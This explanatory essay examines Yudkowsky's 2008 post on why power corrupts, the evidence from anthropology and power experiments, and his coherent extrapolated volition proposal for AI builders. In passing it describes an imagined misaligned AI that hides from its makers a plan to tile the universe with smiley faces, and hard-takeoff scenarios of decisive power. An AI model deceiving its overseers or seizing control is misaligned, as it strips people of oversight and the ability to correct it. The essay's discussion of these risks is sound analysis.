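# Yudkowsky's "Why Does Power Corrupt?" and the question of trusting those who build AI

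## What the 2008 post argues

"Why Does Power Corrupt?" is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning. He published it on the blog Overcoming Bias on 14 October 2008. It is now part of a series called Ethical Injunctions on LessWrong, the discussion site that grew out of that blog. Yudkowsky offers an evolutionary explanation of why people who gain power so often abuse it. He ends by advising that anyone who manages to resist this temptation should look for ways to avoid holding unchecked power at all. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of highly capable AI, and most readers now know him for his pessimism about those dangers. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that in April 2022 he announced, ostensibly as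 an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". In 2025 he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue, as The Decoder reported, that any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone on Earth.

The 2008 essay does not mention AI, but Yudkowsky had been working for years on what he called Friendly AI, a very powerful AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out how one might design such a system. He feared what is now called misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers intended. In *Ethical Injunctions*, a later post in the same series, he pictures a system whose makers get its goals wrong, so that it decides to tile the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces and hides the decision from them. He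 also took seriously the possibility of a hard takeoff, in which an AI improves itself so fast that it soon outmatches everyone else. If that happened and the AI did obey its makers, they could gain decisive power, meaning that no other person, company or state could check or reverse their choices. The essay's theory of what power does to well-meaning people is therefore relevant to the people who build such an AI.

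Yudkowsky also had a technical interest in whether an unfinished AI could keep a rule such as "shut down if you ever conclude that you should fool your programmers", even when its own calculations favoured breaking it. Human ethics was a familiar example of the same problem.

### The sincere revolutionary

The essay opens with Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely. Acton made it in a letter of 5 April 1887 to Mandell Creighton, a fellow historian. The paragraph of the letter that contains it, which Econlib reprints, is about how to judge dead popes and kings. Creighton wanted to presume that they did no wrong, while Acton wanted a presumption against holders of power that grew with their power. He did not explain in that paragraph why power corrupts.

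Yudkowsky looked for the explanation in evolutionary psychology, which studies mental traits as products of natural selection in ancestral conditions. In *Evolutionary Psychology and the Emotions*, Cosmides and Tooby (2000) describe the field's goal as mapping human nature, by which they mean the evolved architecture that humans reliably develop.

Yudkowsky, who has mainly men in mind, begins with reproduction. A man in an ancestral band who used his position to take many wives and give his own children more of the meat would, other things being equal, leave more offspring than a man who did not. Selection would then favour a taste for exploiting power. But the man has to get the position first, and he won't win followers by saying "Put me in charge so that I can take more wives." He could lie about his reasons, though people lie imperfectly and others have evolved to catch them. The aspirant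 with the best prospects believes what he says, so he has nothing to hide.

Yudkowsky had already worked out this step in 2001, using an example of four equally competent hunter-gatherers who all want to be chief. The first says openly that he wants the perks. The second wants to serve the tribe and expects to do about as well as anyone else. The third also wants to serve the tribe, but honestly and mistakenly expects to do far better than his rivals. The fourth wants the perks but lies about it and promises great things. Nobody has a reason to back the first, the second can't promise to do better than his rivals, and the fourth risks being caught lying. The third can promise a great deal and pass every test of sincerity, so a mutation that produced this kind of mistake would spread.

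In 2001 the honest mistake was about ability and trustworthiness. The 2008 essay adds what happens after the victory. The young revolutionary sincerely believes that the old chiefs are corrupt and that the tribe is doomed unless he gets the power to put things right. When he wins, he finds that he enjoys power and tries to keep it, perhaps still thinking that the tribe needs him. He thinks it is right to take many wives, because he deserves some reward, and to help his children, because they seem more deserving than other people's. A new generation of idealists then sees him as a corrupt old chief. Yudkowsky guesses that most of the original communist revolutionaries sincerely wanted to help the workers, until they became a ruling party.

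Yudkowsky offers no data for this account, and he grants at the outset that a sceptic may call it a just-so story. He also concedes that hunter-gatherer bands tend to keep any one man from rising far above the others, so the account would need restating for bands without strong chiefs. In place of data, he relies on the lack of a rival explanation. People do enjoy power over others, and he reasons that the feeling must have come from somewhere.

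The 2008 essay is a follow-up to Yudkowsky's November 2007 post *Evolutionary Psychology*, which separates two kinds of cause. A cognitive cause, such as an intention or a flash of anger, exists physically in a brain. An evolutionary cause is a statistical fact about which ancestors had more children, and no brain contains it, even subconsciously. With this distinction, Yudkowsky had tried to prevent an easy misreading of the story, that idealists secretly want harems. Whether or not Stalin thought himself an altruist, Yudkowsky argues, his brain must have had circuits that registered gains and losses of power and made exercising it pleasant, or power would have had nothing to act on.

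The technical term is adaptation-executer, meaning a creature that acts on drives evolution gave it, without aiming at reproductive success. Yudkowsky took the term from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, and he explains it in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* using taste buds. Fifty thousand years ago, a liking for sugar and fat led people to scarce calories. The same liking now leads them to eat ice cream, which doesn't help their health or their chances of reproducing.

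The revolutionary is in the same position. He sincerely wants to help the tribe, but his brain also contains circuitry that will make power feel good once he has some. The two are connected only through evolution, because many men with both traits had many children. He can't find the circuitry by searching his conscience beforehand, because nothing has activated it yet, so we can't predict from his sincerity how he will behave in office.

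The moral Yudkowsky draws from this differs in tone from Acton's view that great men are almost always bad men. People tend to think of the corrupt as "evil mutants", a phrase from his June 2007 post *Are Your Enemies Innately Evil?*, where he argued that one's enemies usually see themselves as the heroes of their own story. If the evolutionary account is right, all humans share the tyrant's circuitry, including the person condemning him. The young revolutionary's belief that the old rulers are a different and worse kind of creature helps him gain power.

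### The reporter and the crown

Yudkowsky offers his own experience as evidence that the circuitry exists. After a reporter wrote what he regarded as a hatchet job about him, his first time in the press, he wrote an autobiographical story about how the experience felt. As he wrote, it struck him that journalism is a form of unchecked power, because the writer presents one side and the subject can do nothing about it. Now that he was the writer, the mere thought that he could make the reporter look bad without being challenged set off a "huge surge of positive reinforcement", which he compares to the high of discovery or altruism. He had not formed any intention of doing it. He recognised the feeling immediately and sat motionless for a few minutes until he had fought it down, and he never sent the story anywhere.

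This is thin evidence because it is one man's recollection of one occasion, and he already held the theory, so he had a ready explanation for whatever he felt. The prospect of getting even with someone who had hurt him might have produced much the same pleasure without any special circuit for power. Still, if one accepts his description, the timing fits the theory, since he felt the pleasure involuntarily when the opportunity arose, before he had decided anything.

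Yudkowsky also takes the episode to show that people can beat the temptation, which he considers much less deeply rooted in the mind than confirmation bias (noticing mainly what supports one's existing views). One of his reasons is that our ancestors knew nothing of evolutionary psychology, so selection never made the temptation harder to resist for someone who understands how it works. That may be so, but a few minutes' struggle over an unpublished story is a small test. A ruler faces the temptation every day for years, usually among people who gain by telling him he deserves what he takes.

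Yudkowsky's historical example is George Washington, who "refused the temptation of the crown" without knowing about evolution. Yudkowsky suggests that perhaps it was enough to know a little history and to think of the temptation as a sin. Lewis Nicola, an army officer, proposed in a 1782 letter that Washington become king, though no assembly offered him a throne. Washington rebuked Nicola, and the following year he resigned his command and went home. He later served two terms as president under a constitution that let others check and replace him. This history suits the argument rather well, since Yudkowsky objects to unchecked power and not to holding office.

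Yudkowsky uses Washington to illustrate what a person should do after resisting the temptation of power: search for strategies that avoid seizing it, despite being horrified at who else might get it. Having resisted does not qualify that person as a safe and benevolent ruler. Yudkowsky admits one theoretical exception, in which a person might beat the temptation and then find that the only ethical choice left was to seize power. Anyone who claimed to be in that position would have "a large burden of skepticism to overcome".

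### Corrupted hardware

The 2008 essay does not say in any detail why the burden should be so large. Yudkowsky took that up the next day in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He first generalises the revolutionary's story into a pattern in which people evolve to think they are doing something for the good of others, but when they do it, other adaptations turn it to their own benefit. He then asks what a person should do on learning that his own mind works this way. He calls such a mind "corrupted hardware", meaning a human brain whose moral judgements are biased towards its owner's advantage without the owner noticing.

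The bias is hard to notice because, to the person who has it, the need for him to take charge looks like a plain fact about the world rather than a judgement. But if brains like his produce this impression whether or not it is true, having the impression is only weak evidence that it is true.

An invented example shows how weak sincere belief is as evidence that someone would rule well. Suppose 10,000 people in history have wanted to seize power for the common good, and only 1 in 100 of them would rule well. Suppose also that 95% of those who would rule well sincerely believe they would, and so do 90% of the rest, because selection has favoured sincere belief in both groups.

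| | Would rule well | Would rule badly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Of these, sincere believers in their own good rule | 95 | 8,910 | 9,005 |

The chance that a sincere claimant would rule well is 95 divided by 9,005, or about 1.05%, up from 1% before anyone knew he was sincere. His sincerity counts in his favour, but only very slightly, because bad claimants are nearly as likely to be sincere. If only 10% of bad claimants believed in themselves, rather than 90%, and the rest were conscious frauds, a sincere claimant's chance would rise to nearly 9%. So the conclusion depends on the evolutionary story, or at least on the claim that bad rulers mostly begin as honest ones.

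The table also shows how a rule follows. Suppose that, compared with leaving things as they are, each good ruler brings the tribe some benefit and each bad one does it some harm. If every sincere claimant acts on his belief, the tribe gets 95 good rulers and 8,910 bad ones, and it comes out ahead only if a good ruler does about 94 times as much good as a bad one does harm. A tribe whose members all refuse to seize power, however sure they feel, will almost certainly do better. (If somebody else is going to take the throne regardless, then leaving things as they are is not on offer, and the sum settles much less.)

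Yudkowsky calls a rule of this sort an ethical injunction, meaning a rule against an act that one keeps even when breaking it seems to do more good. In 2001 he gave a reason that fits the table, which is that mistaken violations are more probable than correct ones. His version for would-be rulers is deliberately odd. For the good of the tribe, one must not cheat to gain power, even when one's leadership would benefit the tribe. He thinks this wording is wiser than a softer one about what seems to benefit the tribe. A claimant will answer the softer version by saying that his leadership really would benefit the tribe.

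Yudkowsky considers this rule consistent with consequentialism, the view that results alone make acts right or wrong, because he applies that view to the choice of how to think. People who reason that the end justifies the means have tended to produce terrible ends, so he concludes that people should not reason that way. He calls this "reflective consequentialism". To show that the rule is not sacred in itself, he imagines minds with the opposite defect, which overestimate the harm that their self-serving acts do to others. They would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen, so they would need a rule to help themselves even when doing so seemed to hurt the tribe.

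Yudkowsky tests the idea on a standard puzzle in moral philosophy, in which the only way to save five people from a train is to push an innocent person into its path. A human could decline to answer because nobody with corrupted hardware can be as certain of the facts as the puzzle requires. Yudkowsky finds this reply clever but evasive, because the world does sometimes force such choices. For example, every legal system has an implicit answer to how many innocent people it will jail in order to catch the guilty. As a human, he keeps the prohibitions, though he doesn't believe they are ultimate moral truths. He would not impose them on a well-designed AI, which he expects to lack the human bias.

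If the rule rests on a calculation, someone could propose to redo it with the bias included, and to seize power, or rob a bank for charity, only when the act still comes out ahead. In *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky anticipates this and asks who guarantees that the second round of reasoning is any less corrupt than the first. To extend the invented figures, suppose all 9,005 sincere claimants reflect on their own bias, and 80% of the good ones and 70% of the bad ones conclude that they are the exception. That leaves 76 good claimants and 6,237 bad ones, so the chance that any one of them would rule well is 1.2%. Reflection helps only to the extent that it rules out a larger share of the bad claimants than of the good ones, and a bias that distorts the first judgement will probably distort the check on it as well.

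However, Yudkowsky does not make the ban absolute. He compares the exceptional case to a winning lottery ticket. Some tickets win, but feeling lucky does not justify buying one. He doubts he could endorse an injunction that binds a human brain in every possible state of knowledge, because the universe does not guarantee that following it would always be right. There may someday be a person who ought to seize power, but on this account he could not reliably tell from his own conviction that he was that person.

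## Does power change people, or do the wrong people gain it?

In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 post, readers proposed several other reasons why powerful people behave badly, most of which don't assume that humans evolved a taste for exploitation. Choosing leaders more carefully would solve much of the problem if bad people reach the top more often than good ones, but it would give little protection if power turns decent people bad.

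### Four rival explanations

The most popular alternative was a selection effect, in which certain kinds of people reach power rather than power changing them. Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* contrasts this idea with Acton's when it asks why Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, seemed to many Turks to change from a man of the people into a tyrant. Ambition alone would produce some selection, since people who enjoy ordering others about will try harder for jobs that let them do it. Competition would produce more. After Lenin's death Stalin outmanoeuvred his rivals and later had most of them killed, and a Bolshevik with scruples about doing the same was at a disadvantage against him. One of Yudkowsky's readers took the argument further, using the example of Saddam Hussein. If a ruler can keep power only by committing atrocities, anyone unwilling to commit them loses his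 place to someone who is willing, so the surviving rulers would all be killers even if power had never changed anybody's character.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on the risks of AI, objected that Yudkowsky relied too heavily on the idea that all human minds share one design. Natural selection can also maintain a mixture of types, because some strategies work best while they are rare. Cheating, for example, works better when few others cheat. Different institutions would then promote different types. Shulman suggested that the people who gain power in Silicon Valley differ systematically from those who would gain it in elections or inside the Chinese state. Yudkowsky replied that he had yet to hear that all Silicon Valley chief executives were "wise and benevolent tyrants". He added that even if a larger share of them did behave well, he had never said that the temptation of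 power was invincible.

This reply is a large concession, because if some institutions do fill their top posts with people who resist temptation, the claim that we all share the tyrant's circuitry is little help in predicting how a particular leader will behave. In the invented example of 10,000 claimants, the share who would rule well might be far higher than 1 in 100 under one system and far lower under another. Yudkowsky's advice to the individual claimant still holds, however, because a claimant still can't tell from his own conviction whether he would rule well.

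A reader who signed as Constant offered an explanation that depends very little on human psychology. Constant described morality as a way of settling conflicts that develops among people of roughly equal strength, who keep to the rules because breaking them would start fights they might lose. Someone much stronger than everyone else can get his way by force, so he has less reason to compromise. Constant thought the same would hold for any agents with conflicting wishes. But people often treat the weak well when they have nothing to fear from them. Most parents don't rob their small children, and travellers leave tips in restaurants they will never visit again.

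Power may also leave character unchanged but make a person's existing faults more harmful. Everyone has faults such as vanity, a short temper or a soft spot for friends. A shopkeeper who loses his temper may upset a customer, but an angry dictator may have somebody shot, and the people around him are too frightened to object.

Or the ideals may have been harmful from the start. A reader named Steven asked whether Stalin, before he had any power, would have objected to sending many political opponents to the gulags to preserve communism. If not, he never betrayed his ideals. Another reader pointed out that Hitler and Stalin indulged themselves surprisingly little for men who could have had almost anything, and used their power to gain more of it and to hurt their supposed enemies. That behavior is hard to explain with a theory based on extra wives and meat.

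| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Evolved temptation (Yudkowsky) | Sincere people come to enjoy power once they have it, and start to favour themselves and their families |
| Selection | Leaders were worse than average before they rose, and people who get power by lot behave no worse for having it |
| Morality as a bargain | Leaders mistreat only those who can't hit back, and stop as soon as they can |
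| Ordinary flaws | Honest mistakes do more damage as well as greed, and candid critics reduce both |
| Harmful ideals | Leaders carry out what they advocated beforehand, with little profit to themselves |

A single career rarely decides between these, and Stalin's fits several rows of the table at once.

### Did power pay in ancestral times?

Yudkowsky's own explanation depends on the claim that men who exploited power left more descendants. The anthropologist Laura Betzig gathered some of the best evidence for this in *Despotism and Differential Reproduction* (1986), which compared about a hundred societies. Where powerful men could settle disputes in their own favour without fear of punishment, they also tended to have many more wives or concubines than other men. In one extreme case, Moulay Ismail, who ruled Morocco from 1672 to 1727, reputedly fathered 888 children.

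But Moulay Ismail had an army and a treasury, and for most of our species' history people lived in foraging bands that had neither. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), Christopher Boehm, another anthropologist, wrote that such bands tend to gossip about a man who tries to boss the others, make fun of him, ignore his orders or move away. If nothing else works, they sometimes kill him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the rank and file join together to dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. A man who tried to collect wives and meat in such a band was risking his life. Yudkowsky conceded this difficulty in the post but did not answer it.

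Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi partly answered this in 2016 by combining 288 results from 33 non-industrial societies. They found that men of higher status had more reproductive success, with a correlation of 0.19, and that the link was about as strong among foragers as among farmers and herders. Status therefore accounts for less than 4% of the variation in men's reproductive success, though natural selection can act on a small advantage that lasts for many generations. The bigger problem is that they counted hunting skill and physical strength as status, along with wealth and political influence. A good hunter who shares his meat may have more children than other men without exploiting anybody.

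Boehm's account supports Yudkowsky in one respect. Bands must keep restraining would-be bosses because such men keep appearing, so the appetite for power evidently survived. Other apes have it too, and it may be older than our species. Yudkowsky's theory could be restated to fit Boehm's bands, since selection might have favoured an appetite for power that emerges only when neighbours can't punish it. That is close to what Yudkowsky says about unchecked power. The full cycle of idealists turning into chiefs has much less support, because many bands had no chief to replace.

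Phil Goetz, another reader, complained in a later discussion that Yudkowsky had offered a just-so story without defining "corrupt" or showing that people in power are more corrupt than everyone else. Reasoning about our ancestors can't settle whether the powerful are more corrupt, so we should look at what people do when someone gives them power.

### Experiments that hand out power

Experimenters can remove the selection effect by assigning power at random, because the people who get it are then no different, on average, from those who don't.

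The psychologist David Kipnis ran an early experiment on assigned power in 1972, which MacLellan (2013) describes in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* Twenty-eight business students supervised workers in a simulated task. Half of them had powers such as raising or cutting pay and transferring workers, while the rest could only persuade. The managers with powers relied on persuasion in 16% of their 198 attempts to influence a worker. Compared with the other managers, they rated their workers lower and were more inclined to attribute the workers' effort to pay rather than motivation. Only 35% of them wanted to meet a worker for a coffee or a Coke afterwards, compared with 79% of the managers without powers. These attitudes may be a step towards corruption if people find it easier to exploit someone they have stopped respecting, though they aren't corruption in the usual sense because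 they didn't make the managers richer.

MacLellan tried to repeat the study for an undergraduate thesis but recruited only seven students. He reported that they hardly ever used their powers, but he counted only punishments and threats, and every manager who could offer a raise did so. We can therefore learn very little from the thesis about whether Kipnis was right.

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, studied something much closer to what most people mean by corruption. At a Swiss university, they chose 162 business students at random to be leaders, gave each of them one follower or three, and let them divide real money. A leader could accept the default split, give up a little so that the followers gained more, or take extra for himself. For every 5 points he took, the followers lost 6 in total, so the group as a whole ended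 up poorer. Some leaders also had a fourth option that tripled both the gain and the loss.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The percentages are the estimated chances that a leader would make a greedy choice.

In a second experiment, 168 leaders made fifteen decisions each, in three stages of five. Beforehand, the researchers asked all the participants what a responsible leader would do, and told them the result. Only about 3% had picked the greedy option. At the second stage, 72 leaders (the high-power group) received two more followers, and at the third they also got the very greedy option. The other 96 (the low-power group) carried on as before. Among leaders who had not endorsed greed at the start, 19% of the high-power group avoided it throughout the last two stages, compared with 47% of the low-power group.

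The leaders were chosen at random, so selection can't be the whole explanation. The low-power group is also a problem for Constant's theory, because nearly half of them kept to the rule even though their followers were anonymous and could do nothing to them.

It is less clear that power changed anyone's character. With one follower, the ordinary greedy choice cut that person's pay from 70 points to 10. With three followers, the same total loss left each of them with 50, which a leader would feel less guilty about. The extra option then raised the leader's possible gain from 50 points to 150. A student whose character never changed might refuse the small gain and take the large one, as the ordinary-flaws explanation predicts. Most of the increase in greed also came with the larger gain. The estimated chance that a high-power leader would be greedy in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20%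 to 25% when the extra followers were added, a change small enough to be luck, and then to 39% when the larger gain became available.

Bendahan and colleagues also found that power had a stronger effect on leaders with high testosterone. Students who scored high for honesty on a personality test made fewer greedy choices at first, but the researchers found no sign that honesty protected them as their power grew.

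DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). They ran a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment on moral identity, meaning how central being a moral person is to someone's sense of self. People with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, while people with a strong one acted less selfishly. Feeling powerful apparently made the first group less aware of moral questions and the second group more aware of them. This directly challenges Yudkowsky, because his young revolutionary presumably has a very strong moral identity and so should improve in office. But feeling powerful during a survey or an experiment is very different from holding power over other people for years, and the Swiss result on honesty is also a reason for doubt.

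Selection and change may also work together. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes experiments led by Nicole Mead in which receiving power increased people's sense of entitlement, with the worst effects in those who wanted power most. If so, power does the most harm to the people who compete hardest for it. The psychologist Dacher Keltner's account is closer to Yudkowsky's. According to *Avoiding the Perils of Power* (2016), a post on a law blog, Keltner finds that consideration for others helps people gain power, and that they become more self-centered once they have it and no longer depend on those people.

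The pooled evidence is less dramatic. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people, and found that a temporary sense of power did not reliably make people more or less helpful. But the effect seemed to depend heavily on whether other people could see the behaviour. In ten results where they could, power made participants more helpful by 0.75 standard deviations, a large effect. In thirteen where the behaviour was private, it made them less helpful by 0.37, an estimate that just missed statistical significance. That is roughly what one would expect if the danger lies in unchecked power. However, the data table lists four of the thirteen private results as negative numbers with entirely positive confidence intervals, so somebody should recheck the 0.37 figure before anyone relies on it.

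Tyler Sabey led a still larger meta-analysis of more than 400 studies and nearly 270,000 participants. The W. P. Carey School of Business's *Why power makes people bolder* (2026) reports that power was associated with many kinds of bolder behaviour, including helping others and speaking up as well as aggression and sexual harassment. Sabey compares power to caffeine, which "enhances or ignites what would normally be there". This fits Shulman's view better than Yudkowsky's, because it makes a leader's earlier character a useful guide to how he will behave in office.

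### How far to trust the psychology

Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, asked the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen to review academic research on people in power. The resulting review, *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, describes them as breaking social norms, excusing in themselves what they condemn in others, and lying without much stress. Gwern also wisely warned that most of the evidence came from small laboratory studies with slight or imagined changes in power. One paper on the list was co-written by Diederik Stapel, a psychologist notorious for inventing data, though another of its authors said that an inquiry had cleared it. Another paper reported that standing in an expansive "power pose" changed people's hormones and their appetite for risk, but its lead author, Dana Carney, later said that she no longer believed in the effect.

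Something similar happened with research on social class. Psychologists at Berkeley had reported that richer people behaved worse in small experiments, such as by taking more sweets from a jar meant for children. Korndörfer and colleagues (2015) looked for the same pattern in large, representative surveys, several of them with more than 30,000 people, and mostly found the opposite. People of higher class were more likely to volunteer and to give to charity, and they gave away a larger share of their income. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis*, reports that a later review also found a small difference in their favour. Class is not the same as power, since a prison guard on a modest wage has a good deal of power over prisoners. These surveys therefore don't refute the Swiss experiments, but they are a reason not to rely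 too heavily on a few studies of students.

On balance, the evidence favours a mixed answer. People put in charge by chance often take more when they can, but they differ a good deal in how much they take. Careful selection should therefore help, but it will not be enough by itself.

### Does knowing about the bias protect anyone?

Yudkowsky thought that a person who understands the temptation can resist it, as he believed he had done when he was tempted to get even with a reporter. Robin Hanson, the economist with whom he wrote Overcoming Bias, was not impressed. Hanson wrote that once people know many others give in to a temptation, they like to collect stories of times when they resisted it. The new chiefs in Yudkowsky's account might have resisted temptation dozens of times, even while they were abusing their power.

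Yudkowsky answered that such stories still deserve praise, because we want people to refuse to abuse power on particular occasions. But he agreed that a few anecdotes, without a systematic record that neutral third parties vouch for, should not lead us to trust someone as "a good tyrant". By that standard, his own anecdote is not a reason to trust him either. He would praise someone who frames a working constitution far more than he would praise the wisest king.

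Knowing about the bias could even make things worse, if a person concludes that he has corrected for it. At the least, knowing the rule can help very little. The Swiss leaders had said what a responsible leader should do shortly before they played, and most of those with extra power did otherwise.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 was a much larger test. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had said he was getting rich so that he could give the money away. He was a leading funder of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways to do the most good, and many of its members had read Yudkowsky for years. Billions of dollars of FTX customers' money had gone to Bankman-Fried's own trading firm, Alameda Research. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

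After the collapse, people in and around the movement returned to Yudkowsky's warning about corrupted hardware, but the case also fits other explanations. In messages that the journalist Kelsey Piper published in Vox soon afterwards, Bankman-Fried agreed that his talk about ethics had largely been a front. If he meant that, he looks more like a conscious fraud who rose because he was good at deceiving people. If his ideals were sincere, they may have been dangerous before he had any power. Earlier that year, he had told the economist Tyler Cowen, with some caveats, that he would accept a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of losing it.

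Several of Bankman-Fried's early colleagues left Alameda in 2018 after disputes about how he ran it, and TIME reported in 2023 that some of them had warned leaders of the effective altruism movement about him. Those leaders knew the arguments about good intentions and corrupted judgement well, but the movement kept taking his money until FTX failed.

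## Yudkowsky's answer for AI builders: refer the choice to humanity

The advice to avoid unchecked power is hard to follow for people who build a controllable AI in a hard takeoff. Washington could resign his command because Congress and the states would carry on without him. A team whose AI outmatches everyone else has no such option. Any instructions the team gives the AI will shape everybody's future, and if the team walks away, it leaves the AI to whoever takes control of it next. Switching the AI off would help only until another team built one. Since the builders already have the power, they need a way to use it without ruling.

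Yudkowsky proposed an answer four years before the essay, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). He wrote that the programmers of a Friendly AI are "ordinary shmucks" who don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. He therefore thought they should have the AI work out what humanity would agree on wanting if people knew more and thought better, and act on that. He called this coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

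### How CEV would work

Yudkowsky explains the idea with the example of a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. If the diamond is in box B, handing him box A doesn't help him, because he would have asked for box B had he known. Fred's volition is what he would choose if he knew more, had more time to think and were more like the person he wishes he were.

In a harder case, Fred decides to kill a man named Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that could read Fred's mind might find that his real motive is hatred, and that he believes hatred never justifies killing. A better Fred would be horrified by the plan, so the AI should not count it as part of his volition. Fred deceives himself much as the young revolutionary does, and CEV is supposed to correct for such self-deception in everyone, including the people who built the AI.

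The AI would do this for all living people and act where their extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky didn't want a simple majority vote, since a strong and clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused wish of 60%. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop safely. He meant CEV only as a starting procedure, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace with a constitution, a different kind of AI or nothing at all.

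Yudkowsky refused to write even a bill of rights into the procedure, because he thought that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

### Dennis and the al-Qaeda programmers

Yudkowsky often heard the objection to CEV that people disagree about what is fair. He imagines a man named Dennis who thinks it fair that he should own the world. He asks the objector, as a third party, whether Yudkowsky should listen to Dennis. The objector can't reply "No, give the world to me", because Yudkowsky will delete the objector's name from any advice before reading it. Even a selfish person then has no reason to recommend giving the world to whoever claims it, since the winner would almost certainly be somebody else.

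This deals with Dennis but does not rule out many other schemes. A comment on Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later page on a website where Yudkowsky explained his ideas, lists some of them: giving equal weight to every living person, giving equal weight to everyone who has ever lived, or weighting people by their present influence. None of these rules names anyone, but a rich person would know which one favored him. The commenter adds that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, which is an odd way to avoid a fight with them. The page's case for equal weights is that living people are a simple group to settle on and include everyone who could join such a fight.

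The other test began with people asking what would happen if al-Qaeda's programmers wrote the AI. Yudkowsky thought they would most likely make a technical mistake and kill everyone, as well-meaning academics would. But even if they were skilled enough to succeed and sincerely afraid of ruining the future, it would be useless to advise them to adopt liberal values. In his story, the programmers wonder what advice to give an atheistic American Jew who is writing a superintelligence. One suggests telling him to study the Qur'an, and another points out that he would never listen.

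Advice is useful only if each side could accept it from the other. Yudkowsky thinks such advice would be to distrust one's present self, extrapolate a wiser one, and include the whole world, because neither side could persuade the other to include only its own people. He then follows this advice himself.

In the story, enemies could accept the same procedure because each expects wiser people to come to agree with him. Their agreement might be fragile, though, since Yudkowsky has to warn the programmers sternly not to check whether humanity ended up Muslim. The story also assumes that the builders fear they are wrong. The young revolutionary has no such fear, and nothing about CEV would make him use it.

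### What the builders still decide

Builders who adopt CEV keep considerable influence. Yudkowsky writes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." The builders write the first definition of what it means to know more or think better, and he acknowledges that different definitions might lead to different final results. They may shut the AI down at any time before the final launch, but they may not adjust a running CEV to get results they like better, which he would count as taking over the world.

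If one version fails, the builders may try another, up to about three in all. Yudkowsky calculates that this gives them 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). Sixteen tries would give them four bits, and he would regard a team that needed so many as incompetent. But this count understates their influence, because it leaves out every decision that went into writing the three versions. It also ignores how much depends on each choice, even though a single bit is enough to decide whether the AI runs at all.

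He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Somebody should probably look, since a mistake could kill everyone, but looking brings temptation. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a CEV, peek at the future and recoil because nobody in it dies gloriously in battle. It suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn only the verdict.

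The same page gives the project's contributors a further power, in case most of humanity turns out to be selfish at heart and would, for example, happily keep artificial people as slaves. The AI would extrapolate the contributors separately, weighted by how much they contributed, and let these wiser versions of them approve or reject the plan for everyone. If they rejected it, the AI would try again, leaving out any wishes that people would pursue without regard for everyone else's welfare if they had the power. If they rejected that as well, the AI would shut down. This is a sensible precaution, but it gives the contributors a larger vote than anyone else, and Yudkowsky had said in 2004 that programmers didn't deserve one.

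### The argument with Hanson

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about AI on their blog in late 2008 and later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson thought a hard takeoff very unlikely. On 9 December he described Yudkowsky's vision as a story in which a small team of geniuses creates a god that forever loves what the team wants it to love. Yudkowsky replied two days later, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, that the good guys do not put their own values into a Friendly AI. He was a strong individualist and hoped a superintelligence would set up better rules for the world and then fade into the background, but he considered himself barred from programming even that.

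Hanson answered that "even very meta loves are loves". In his view, an AI that follows an impartial procedure would still be doing what Yudkowsky wanted, and many people would see the attempt to put it in charge of the world as an act of war against them.

Hanson's objection that CEV is its author's preference is correct but weak. Yudkowsky compared himself to someone who volunteers to split a pie into three shares. That person and someone who grabs the whole pie are both doing what they want, but they are not on the same moral level. If they were, Yudkowsky said, one might as well call George Washington a tyrant who wanted democracy.

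The pie analogy is a weaker answer to the charge of war. Three people standing around a pie can see the knife and object, but most of humanity might not hear of the AI until it was running. When Hanson remarked that the world might have a year to destroy an AI that took two years to grow powerful, Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of. Such secrecy would prevent people from refusing a plan meant to carry out their own wishes. One reader also disliked the comparison with Washington, who had led a violent war of secession and later put down a farmers' rebellion.

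On 15 December, in *Not Taking Over the World*, Yudkowsky asked Hanson what he would do if somebody gave him unlimited power. Doing nothing would not be neutral, because it would leave people sick when he could cure them. He would also lack a ruler's usual excuse for spying on opponents or restraining them, because nobody could overthrow him. If he did so anyway, he would be "simply a tyrant who enjoys power". Hanson said he would think very carefully and look for good advice. He approved of Yudkowsky's working on such plans, and worried only that they would draw too much attention away from more likely futures.

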